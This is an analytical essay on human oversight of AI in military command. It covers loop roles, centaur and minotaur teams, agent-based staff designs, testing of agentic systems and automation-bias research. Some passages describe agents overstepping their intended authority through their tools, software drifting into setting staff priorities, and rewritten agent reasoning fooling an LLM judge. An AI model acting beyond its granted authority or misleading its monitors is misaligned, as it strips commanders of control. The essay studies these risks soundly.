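The most common labels describe a person's role in a single decision. Someone in the loop must approve each action before it happens. Someone on the loop watches and can step in, but the action goes ahead if they do nothing. Someone out of the loop learns of the result after the software has acted by itself.

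Suppose a supply section uses software to reroute convoys. A drone image suggests that a bridge on the main supply route has collapsed, and a fuel convoy will pass the last turn-off before it in 12 minutes. The software proposes a longer road through the hills, but the supply officer is busy for the next 15 minutes.

| Officer's position | Who proposes | Who checks | Who can stop the order | What the convoy does |
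|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Software | The officer, before the order goes out | The officer, by withholding approval | Drives on towards the bridge |
| On the loop | Software | The officer, within a five-minute window | The officer, by cancelling in time | Turns into the hills after five minutes |
| Out of the loop | Software | Nobody beforehand | Nobody, though the officer can send a new order later | Turns into the hills at the turn-off |

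An officer's silence counts as refusal when the officer is in the loop and as consent when the officer is on the loop. The convoy does better with silence as consent if the bridge is down, but with silence as refusal if the image shows only a shadow or the enemy has faked the damage to lure the convoy into an ambush. The choice also depends on whether anyone can undo the action, since trucks can turn round when a scout reports that the bridge is intact, but nobody can recall an artillery shell after it is fired.

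These labels leave out everything that happened before the decision. The officer may have approved the hill road without knowing a third road existed. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an AI agent that chooses its own sources already has some power to decide, because its choice determines what information the commander has. They add that when people approve almost every recommendation, the system is in effect making the decisions. A high approval rate may also mean the recommendations are good, so Richard and colleagues want headquarters to record each refusal and the reason for it.

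### The centaur and its record in chess

In a centaur team, named after the half-human, half-horse creature, the human directs and the machine assists. The idea comes from chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The computers caught the tactical slips that Kasparov would normally have punished.

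In 2005 an online chess tournament let people and computers team up however they liked. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, although grandmasters had entered with powerful machines. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at querying the programs and comparing the results. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone and, more surprisingly, a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

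The Fort Polk brigade that dictated its plan to a transcription tool worked much like a centaur team, because the software could neither choose a course of action nor issue an order.

Chess no longer gives much support to the centaur model. The best programs now play far better than any human, and a person who overrules one in an ordinary game will usually choose a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, top-level games nearly always end in draws, so players can gain little from a better process for using the programs.

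Suppose software is right in 95 of 100 decisions, and an officer disagrees with it ten times and is right in three of those cases. If the officer overrules it all ten times, the team gets 91 right, fewer than the software alone, but if the officer overrules it only in those three cases, the team gets 98. A good process therefore has to help people tell which disagreements to act on. Chess players can seldom do this now, because the program has the same information about the board and calculates further. Officers have a better chance when they have information the software lacks, such as that the hill road floods after rain. Their advantage will shrink if more of that information reaches the system.

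### The minotaur

Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke reverse the arrangement in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023). A minotaur has a bull's head on a human body, and in a minotaur team the machine gives instructions and people carry them out. They were replying to Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had popularised the idea of "centaur warfighting".

One argument for machine commanders is that computers do well at tasks people find intellectually hard, such as strategy games, while robots struggle with things people find easy, such as climbing through a damaged building. An army fighting on land may therefore find its commanders easier to replace than its infantry. If a machine commander also won more battles and lost fewer soldiers, the army would have military and moral reasons to use it.

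The argument is weaker inside a headquarters, where the work does not require climbing through buildings. A machine that could direct the staff could probably also do much of their work. The remaining people would mainly gather facts that no sensor records, deal with allies and talk to subordinate commanders. Better robots would also weaken the contrast between minds and bodies, but would not return command to people.

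A headquarters could drift into this arrangement one task at a time. Software that detects a gap in its information might tell an intelligence officer to call a patrol near the bridge, then tell the supply officer to hold six trucks. Each instruction may be sensible, and the chief of staff could overrule it, but the software would be setting the staff's priorities. An article in Military Strategy Magazine mentions speculation that commanders themselves will become the agents of advanced AI systems.

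Such a commander might receive a plan that nobody can explain. Pfaff discusses a historical parallel from *Alien Oracles*, a 2025 essay by Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair. During the Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War, General Ulysses S. Grant left his supply lines, manoeuvred between two enemy forces and crossed the Mississippi with no protected line of retreat. The plan broke the accepted principles of the time, and even his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman did not see its merits, but Grant captured Vicksburg.

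A staff that rejected every plan it could not justify would have rejected Grant's. But Pfaff concedes that Grant may have been gambling under political pressure, and one success is not enough to tell insight from luck. People are also more likely to remember the strange plans that worked than the ones that failed. A machine's unexplained plans would deserve more trust if it had a long record of such plans in realistic tests, with the failures included.

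The power to stop a machine also depends on having an alternative. If software writes an order in two hours and the staff would need ten, a commander with six hours left cannot discard the software's plan and have the staff write a new one. The commander can amend it or fall back on an older plan. A headquarters that wants a real veto therefore has to keep a simple plan written by the staff ready.

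### Three designs for a staff of agents

Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, propose reorganising the whole headquarters. They argue that its division into personnel, intelligence, operations, supply and other sections dates from Napoleon's time, and that the staff has grown too large and slow. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, Jensen adds that sprawling command posts are easy targets for missiles and drones, as strikes on Russian headquarters in Ukraine have shown. He and Strohmeyer want a smaller staff, with AI agents doing much of its work. They propose three designs, each based on the ideas of a different sociologist.

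The Networked Staff, which draws on Bruno Latour, keeps today's sections but gives each one an agent. A small intelligence team might work with its agent on the enemy's likely courses of action. The result goes straight to the artillery section's agent, which looks for areas to target and checks them against the ammunition available. Human specialists review what the agents produce before it reaches the commander.

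The Relational Staff, based on Harrison White's work, groups agents into complete planning teams called "netdoms". One team might plan a defence that channels the attackers into artillery fire, while another plans an early strike to disrupt them. A human "switcher", probably the commander, gives the teams their problems and chooses between their plans.

In the Adaptive Staff Model, inspired by Andrew Abbott, planning is a continuous cycle. If the commander wants a defence tied to a ridge and a river, for example, the staff works with a planning agent, adding historical cases and its own tactical ideas. Other agents then check the plan against the state of the units, their supplies and the enemy's likely approaches, and send back corrections. The commander chooses from the updated options, and the cycle repeats as the battle changes.

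| Design | Who proposes | Who checks | Who can stop the plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | An agent in each section | Human specialists | The commander | Broken links between agents; slow human reviews |
| Relational | Competing teams of agents | One or a few switchers | The switcher | Too much depends on very few people |
| Adaptive | Staff and planning agent together | Other agents, then the staff | The commander | Constant revision and conflicting recommendations |

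Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that an enemy might blackmail or assassinate switchers before a war, because trained replacements would be scarce. They also worry that the Adaptive Staff's agents could delay action by waiting for one more update.

Constant revision could also disrupt subordinate units. If a battalion needs four hours to prepare and headquarters changes its orders every hour, the battalion will always be preparing for an outdated plan. An Adaptive Staff would have to withhold most of its revisions and issue a new order only when the change was worth the disruption.

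### How the study scored them

The researchers loaded more than 200 texts on the three sociologists, staff history, and American and Chinese doctrine into Scale AI's Donovan platform. They then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to work out what kind of staff each theory implied, list its strengths and weaknesses, and assess it against three Chinese campaigns. The campaigns, typically against Taiwan, were a blockade, a wave of missile and other strikes, and a landing. In three workshops, groups of about ten experienced officers discussed the output, but the scores came from the language models.

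| Campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Firepower strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Average of the three rows | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| Published overall average | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer list among their key findings that the Adaptive Staff scored highest across all models and scenarios, and Jensen repeats in Defense One that it won in each case. But in their appendix, the Relational Staff won the landing by a clear margin. The appendix figures also don't match the Adaptive Staff's published overall average of 4.39. Its three campaign scores average 4.23, which would still put it first. For the other two designs, the published overall figure equals the average of the three campaigns.

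The bigger problem is that no staff used the designs to plan anything. Language models scored organisations that language models had helped to design. Each design received 90 scores from three models, and the differences between designs were statistically significant. These scores show that the models rated one description higher fairly consistently, but they don't measure how the designs would perform in battle. A design built around adapting to change will naturally sound adaptable in a written description.

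The study also did not score a present-day staff, so it cannot support another of its key findings, that smaller staffs consistently produced more viable options faster than larger traditional ones. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative, and their first recommendation is a programme of wargames to test different staff designs against the same threats. According to the CSIS page for the study, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the Pentagon's chief AI office funded it and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, the company that makes Donovan.

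Jensen and Strohmeyer favour the Adaptive Staff overall, but they see a risk in using it during the opening days of a blockade, when a small clash could start a war. They think it might miss a political signal, whereas human switchers could offer a safeguard like the restraint of the Soviet submarine commanders who helped prevent a war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Yet the language models' answers favoured the Adaptive Staff for the blockade too. A headquarters might reasonably use the slower design, with human switchers, while the politics are uncertain and change to the Adaptive Staff once fighting is under way, but it would have to train for both.

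### Planning without separate steps

McDowell and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory had already described a similar continuous process, in which a suite of programs would create, analyse and compare COAs simultaneously and keep updating them during the battle. This would merge several steps of the military decision-making process (MDMP), including COA development and wargaming. They reject both software that merely helps people with their existing tasks and machines that replace most of the staff.

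People would do different work from today's planners. In one of the paper's fictional accounts, Staff Sergeant Hill belongs to a team that adjusts the machine's plans. Hill can speak to the program, sketch on a board, move units around a virtual map or mark part of a plan as bad. The software changes the plan at once and shows the new risks and benefits. Other teams study each option from an intelligence, artillery or supply perspective, and the commander makes the final choice.

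In this model, people and machines both propose plans and specialists check them, though the checking could become exhausting. Hill's old intelligence team had to understand every viable plan well enough to advise on it, while the software kept producing new ones. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to understand a plan and six new ones arrive each hour, the team needs at least two analysts doing nothing else. Limiting the number of plans under discussion would probably help more than faster software.

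The second account shows what might happen when communications fail. Major Mahomes's unit is jammed, and the software suggests a cautious attack that is probably also near the top of most other units' lists. A bolder plan could bring full success with slightly fewer casualties, but it needs help from a battalion far to the west that may not know about it. After another officer gets a short message through the jamming, the bolder plan's estimated chance of success rises, and Mahomes orders it.

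This resembles mission command, because Mahomes decides without asking permission. The danger is that he has to trust an on-screen estimate of what the other units are doing. If the plan needs five units and each independently has a 90% chance of choosing it, the chance that all five choose it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The units would coordinate better if they had agreed beforehand which plan to use when communications failed, even if the software later found a better one.

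McDowell and colleagues present a vision but no test results. They doubt that one model of teaming can suit every task, since the right balance between human and machine depends on how complex the task is, how quickly someone must act and how certain the information is. Routine fuel calculations might need no human approval, while a decision to abandon a town would need a lot of human thought.

### The headquarters as one thinking system

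Pfaff argues that studying one person with one machine misses how a headquarters works. He treats its people, software, maps, networks and procedures as one distributed cognitive system. The idea comes from Edwin Hutchins's study of ship navigation, in which some sailors take bearings and others plot them on a chart, so no one person works out the ship's position alone. AI changes such a system by moving some of the cognitive work to a part that people cannot easily inspect.

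Pfaff thinks a program's past results are weak evidence of the quality of its plans, because luck can make a sound plan fail or a poor one succeed. He therefore proposes judging the whole system by three kinds of fit with its surroundings. The supply section's doubtful bridge illustrates all three.

**Representational fit** is how well the system's picture matches the real situation and helps people understand it. The supply officer needs to know how old the drone image is and how likely the damage is, without reading every sensor report. Pfaff also considers the drawbacks of making the picture, because a headquarters that transmits constantly is easier to find.

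One of his suggested measures, the F1 score, combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that the software finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the software reports 20 damaged bridges, 12 of them correctly, and misses three others, its precision is 60%, its recall is 80% and its F1 score is about 0.69. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A supply officer may care more about recall, because a false alarm causes a detour while a missed collapse could strand a convoy.

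**Inferential fit** is how well the system forms and tests explanations. The dark gap in the image might be a collapsed span, a shadow or painted cloth the enemy has laid across the road. A system with good fit would consider all three and look for evidence to tell them apart, such as vehicles that crossed after the drone took its picture. Pfaff proposes that people score each explanation for how well it accounts for the evidence, agrees with what they already know, suits the current situation and helps the commander act.

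**Adaptive fit** is how well the system's output supports good decisions and how well the system learns from the results. If a scout reports that the bridge is intact, the software should correct the record, reconsider the convoy's route and treat similar shadows more cautiously next time. The staff should learn too, perhaps by sending a scout sooner. Pfaff wants staffs to repeat the scoring in each cycle and watch the trend, because one good decision may be luck.

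Pfaff's measures assess the quality of the picture and the reasoning, which Matei and Reed's four measures do not. But he has not tried them in an exercise, and several depend on the judgement of the people whose work they assess. He also defines a good enough fit as one better than the enemy's, which a staff cannot measure during a war.

Pfaff takes another measure, "cognitive resonance", from Attila Márton Putnoki and Tamás Orosz. They define it as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program whose recommendations always matched what the commander wanted to hear could score 1, so staffs should use the measure to find out whether people understand the software's advice, and judge separately whether the advice is right.

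Pfaff also recommends that designers mark the points where a person must intervene. For the convoy, one such point might be when a new route leaves the area that friendly troops control. This would turn a general promise of human oversight into a rule that a program could enforce and an inspector could check.

### Where an agent's authority ends

Such rules matter more when agents can use tools and give tasks to one another. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and promised to test it rigorously. Richard and colleagues examine what testing could prove about such systems. They drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They did not test any systems themselves, and classified programmes may use methods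 they could not see.

They found that current tests rely on eight assumptions that are less reliable for agents. Three concern what testers can specify in advance, three whether the system stays the same, and two combining and supervising agents.

| What testers assume | Why agents weaken the assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They can specify the system's behaviour, its inputs and its connections | Agents choose actions, sources and tools as they work | A coalition partner connects a system with its own rules of engagement |
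| Results are repeatable and stay valid, and the goal stays fixed | Small differences build up, memory accumulates and priorities shift | A new watch officer inherits an agent's guesses mixed in with real observations |
| Parts that work separately will work together | Each agent interprets what another has written | Supply, strike and reconnaissance plans assume different timetables |
| A person can supervise the system | Software sets the pace of work | An officer has to review changes faster than anyone can read them |

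It is hard to set the limits of an agent's authority. In one scenario, an agent that allocates forces proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester may see both as the same kind of action, a change to a unit's task, and so could assume that a test of the harmless change covers the disastrous one. Richard and colleagues warn that an agent will exercise whatever authority its tools allow, whether or not a commander meant to grant it.

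The safest way to limit an agent is therefore to place a separate program between it and its tools, to check each proposed action against fixed rules and block those that break them. One rule might require the operations officer's approval before anyone moves a unit that protects the main attack. This rule works only if the data correctly identifies those units. A rule about who may move a unit is also much easier to write than one that captures everything a commander intends.

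In another scenario, about disciplined initiative, an agent changes the priorities of several headquarters during a campaign. It may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. The orders could look identical either way, so testers need to examine the steps that led to the change as well as the final answer. They can use another language model to judge those steps, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which altering an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. The record of which sources the agent opened and which tools it used is harder to fake than its written reasoning.

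Richard and colleagues conclude that tests can support narrow claims better than broad ones. An army might show that an agent can safely suggest convoy routes in a defined area, using named sources and with no power to issue orders. That would be little evidence that the agent could run a division's supply. The evidence also goes out of date as the agent's memory and tools change, so they want approvals to have expiry conditions and a named owner. Comparisons between teams of agents also need many repeated runs, because in a study they cite, the reported effects of seven out of ten recent methods for coordinating agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

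### Who checks when agents work together

Adding agents does not necessarily add checking. When staff officers fit their plans together, they catch some mistakes by talking to one another. In the scenario with three mismatched plans, a coordinating agent combines the plans instead, and Richard and colleagues point out that this removes the officers' check. They also warn that an error can seem more authoritative each time an agent passes it on. Agents might even leave the checking to one another, as people in groups sometimes do.

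That would be a problem for the Relational Staff, in which one team of agents can look for faults in another team's plan. Jensen and Strohmeyer's switcher could receive several plans that had supposedly passed review, even though no agent had taken responsibility for finding their errors.

A headquarters could try assigning one agent to check the others' work. For the three mismatched plans, the coordinating agent could first publish the timetable and list of units that every agent must use. The checking agent could then hold back the combined plan until all three parts matched, and tell the operations officer about any part that did not match. Exercises would have to test whether this works when an enemy feeds the agents false information.

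## Over-reliance on machine advice

Agents can check one another's work, but an officer usually decides whether to act on the result and may trust it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, but writers on military AI tend to use the term for every such failure, often including three other problems. Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer one hears. Skill loss is the decline of an ability that people stop using. Shared-model error occurs when many staffs rely on one model and so make the same mistake.

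An army needs to tell these problems apart because a fix for one may not help with another. Officers who have kept their skills can still accept a bad recommendation when tired, and even alert officers can all miss an error if every headquarters has the same wrong map.

### Why people stop checking

Checking a machine's recommendations takes effort and usually turns up nothing. If software is wrong once in 20 recommendations, an officer who checks them all finds a mistake fairly often. If it is wrong once in 500, the officer may go days without finding one, and checking begins to feel pointless. Better software can therefore get less scrutiny. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

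*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes another motive for deferring to machines, which psychologists call moral buffering. People feel less guilt about a bad outcome if they can share the decision with a machine, so they may defer to it to protect themselves.

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, for example by sending a convoy over a bridge that the software marks as intact although a patrol has reported it down. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because no alert appeared. Errors of omission are harder to catch because there is no recommendation to question.

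### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air-defence systems show how an organisation's habits affect these errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. These are weapons, not planning tools, but their crews also have to judge a machine's output quickly. Both systems can identify an incoming aircraft or missile and, in their most automatic mode, fire at it unless a person stops them.

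The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said its training consisted more of rote drills than of practice in judgement. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target without providing a real check.

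The Navy relied more on its sailors' judgment than on the Aegis combat system. Several qualified people worked on identifying each contact, and their training warned them that the equipment might fail. Yet in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels and had been warned of an attack, reported a military aircraft descending.

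The comparison cannot show which policy is safer. The disasters happened 15 years apart, under different threats, and nobody has compared them with the number of times each crew was right. A Defense Science Board review also blamed the Patriot deaths on a series of human and machine failures, including poor displays and software. The two cases do show that a military can make its people err in either direction, and that teaching them to distrust the machine can also get people killed.

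### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple national-security task. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from features such as wing and tail shape whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most of the ten rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and the person could keep or change their answer.

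People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that they switched 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know.

Switching, though, measures the influence of advice, whether good or bad. The 16% could reflect sensible doubt or a stubborn refusal of good advice. The result at the top of the scale also comes from few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI. All the factors in the analysis together explained very little of the variation in who switched. The curve is a reason to be wary of a short AI course that leaves officers overconfident, but it cannot be used to predict how a particular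 officer will behave.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%, including rounds where the advice was right in the total. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, according to a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, AI background and practice scores.

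Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap. But AI background made no significant difference in their model, which casts doubt on exposure to AI as an explanation. The two groups also took the test three years apart, with the public taking it in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures probably overstate how often people rejected correct advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in 44% of rounds, which would give about 519 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched a cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and changed nothing would apparently count as having rejected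 correct advice.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real AI targeting system. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no sign of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

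A comparison of approval rates does not show which approvals were mistakes. Soldiers who trust software less than they trust an intelligence officer may still trust both too much. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. The commenter contrasted the result with reports of 20-second approvals for targets picked by Israel's Lavender system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think those early reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

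In 2024, Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer trainees short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to fire a remote weapon. Some films carried labels, like those of object-recognition software, that correctly or wrongly identified what the stranger was holding. Neither correct nor wrong labels made a significant difference to how often the trainees chose correctly. But the trainees knew that the labels could be wrong and could look at the stranger themselves, whereas an officer reading a summary of 1,000 reports can't see the events directly. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

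The evidence from more senior officers is about their opinions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. The officers expressed more trust in systems that were precise, non-lethal, partly under human control and subject to international oversight. These preferences are sensible, but a survey cannot show whether the same officers would check a recommendation when they are tired.

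These experiments are good evidence that soldiers do not automatically approve whatever a machine suggests. They are weaker evidence about how staff behave in a headquarters, because participants made brief, isolated choices with an unfamiliar tool. Headquarters staff might use the same software for months and find it right nearly every time, and people are most likely to stop checking under those conditions.

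### The game of July 18, 2025

Anchoring can occur without machine advice. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. When the wheel stopped at 10, the median guess was 25%, and when it stopped at 65, the median was 45%. People seem to start from the number they have and stop adjusting too soon. A first plan can anchor a staff more strongly, because the staff then collects information and assigns work to fit it.

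Over-reliance on machine advice probably occurred on July 18, 2025, in an Army War College game, when a team accepted a plan from the AI system Donovan that ignored resource limits. The organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of problems in earlier games, but the team asked for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The players built on that plan for half an hour before they noticed the flaw, and one of them still defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

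The half hour and the remark illustrate different problems. During the half hour, the players had not yet seen the flaw, and they might have spent just as long on a bad first plan from a colonel. The player who made the remark knew about the flaw and still appealed to the machine's authority, which is automation bias.

The game is one anecdote, as Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge, and they do not compare the team with one that received a flawed plan from a person. Still, the game raises a practical difficulty with Shackelford and Lilly's advice that leaders treat AI solutions as starting points. That is better than treating them as orders, but people anchor on starting points.

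### When checking makes the result worse

Suppose an AI gives the right answer 90% of the time. A reviewer examines every answer, wrongly overrides 5% of the correct ones and repairs half of the errors. The team is then right 90.5% of the time:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.905

If the reviewer corrects only a fifth of the errors, the team is right 87.5% of the time, and the headquarters would have been right more often by accepting every answer without review.

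| For every 1,000 answers | Right answers spoiled | Errors repaired | Wrong answers left | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| Reviewer overrides 5%, repairs half | 45 | 50 | 95 | 90.5% |
| Reviewer overrides 5%, repairs a fifth | 45 | 20 | 125 | 87.5% |
| Reviewer overrides 1%, repairs a fifth | 9 | 20 | 89 | 91.1% |

The last row shows that a reviewer who catches few errors can still help by rarely spoiling a right answer.

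In general, if the AI is right a share *a* of the time, and the reviewer spoils a share *w* of its right answers and repairs a share *r* of its errors, checking raises accuracy only when

(1 − a) × r > a × w

If an AI is right 90% of the time and a human reviewer wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers, the reviewer must fix more than 45% of its errors to improve overall accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same rate of wrong overrides reduces accuracy even when the reviewer fixes every error, so reviewers must become much more selective as the AI improves.

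The calculation assumes that each question has one right answer, that overriding a right answer always produces a wrong one, and that the reviewer's error rates stay constant. It also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which is seldom true in war. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as overriding a right one. The machine alone then causes 100 × 10 = 1,000 units of harm. With the reviewer who repairs a fifth of the errors and overrides 5% of the right answers, the total is 80 × 10 + 45 = 845 units, so checking is worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy.

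Lushenko cites a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever did better alone. Most of the experiments were not about war, but the result shows that adding a human check does not guarantee a better decision.

### Matching reliance to reliability

An officer can do as much damage by rejecting a machine's good advice as by accepting its bad advice. The aim is to rely on software as much as its record justifies, which will be more in some conditions than in others.

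Suppose software judges from daylight images whether a bridge is intact and is right 90% of the time, while an officer using the same images is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the software is right in 79% of the cases where they disagree, so the officer should usually defer to it. At night the software's accuracy falls to 60% and the officer's stays at 70%. The officer is then right in 61% of disagreements and should usually overrule the software. An officer who always defers to the software, or always overrules it, would therefore make more mistakes on average than one who defers by day and overrules it at night.

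The West Point cadets did adjust their reliance in one respect, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they were told the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The matched public sample made almost no distinction. But the experimenters had made the advice right or wrong regardless of the description, so the cadets were responding to a claim about reliability. Officers in a headquarters would need the software's actual record, broken down by task and conditions.

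### Does command intuition decay?

Skill loss is slower than automation bias and harder to see. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that it threatens what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. In their account, officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeated independent judgement. An officer who keeps deferring to software gets less of that practice, so the ability fades. A young officer may never develop it, which would be worse than losing it, because an experienced commander can refresh an old skill.

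The mechanism is plausible, but one of their main figures measures deference at one moment rather than decay over time. They cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted 60–80% of automated recommendations, even demonstrably wrong ones. This is far above the 8.3% for West Point cadets, so the rate evidently depends a great deal on the task and the people. To detect decay, researchers have to test people without the software before and after they have used it for some time.

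*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or patients may explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also much simpler than commanding a division, so the finding may not apply to military command.

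Pilots offer a closer parallel. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If officers are similar, a staff that has relied on AI might still be able to write an order by hand but struggle to notice when the order no longer suits the situation.

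Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita discuss the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall from which it never recovered. Many analysts suspected that automation had weakened the pilots' skills, but many confusing alarms also contributed, so it is unclear how much any loss of skill mattered.

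None of this evidence comes from studies of commanders, but it makes some decline in skill likely where officers stop doing the thinking themselves. It also suggests that trainers should test judgement before they test typing or map drawing.

### One model in many headquarters

Headquarters that use the same model may share its blind spots. For example, three battalions that rely on one system may all mistake the same decoy column for a real one. If a corps asks two divisions that use the same model to confirm an assessment, it may get the same wrong answer twice and take the agreement as proof. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it makes armies worse at recognising novelty and deception.

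An enemy also has more to gain from studying a model that every headquarters shares. If it obtains a copy, it can test hundreds of decoy patterns in private, then deceive every headquarters at the same time with one that works.

Sharing a system also has an advantage. Engineers can correct an error everywhere at once, though only after someone has found it, whereas bad habits in 40 staffs have to be corrected one staff at a time.

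### Which remedies work

Researchers have tested several of the proposed remedies, though mostly on civilians.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking before asking the model | Anchoring, automation bias | Less over-reliance in a laboratory; users disliked it |
| Showing uncertainty | Automation bias | Trust followed reliability better; decisions did not improve |
| Seeding known errors in training | Automation bias | More checking in a small experiment |
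| Practising without AI | Skill loss | Indirect evidence from pilots |
| Asking a second model | Shared-model error | Limited, because models often make the same mistakes |

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to work on a problem before they consult AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, but participants gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings, so a headquarters would probably have to enforce the practice. A delay alone may not be enough, since the War College team had one and still adopted Donovan's plan. Writing down an answer first would also give planners a record to compare with the machine's answer.

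**Showing uncertainty.** Marking a tank symbol "55% likely" gives the operator a reason to check it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that showing an AI's confidence helped people trust it at the right times, but did not by itself improve their decisions. For that, people also needed knowledge that the AI lacked. The percentage must also be accurate, or it will make errors more convincing.

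Explanations carry a similar risk. In the Israeli experiment, more information made soldiers as willing to act on software as on human intelligence, which is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. When researchers gave clinicians deliberately biased diagnostic software, the clinicians were 9.1 percentage points less accurate than they had been unaided, even though the software explained its answers.

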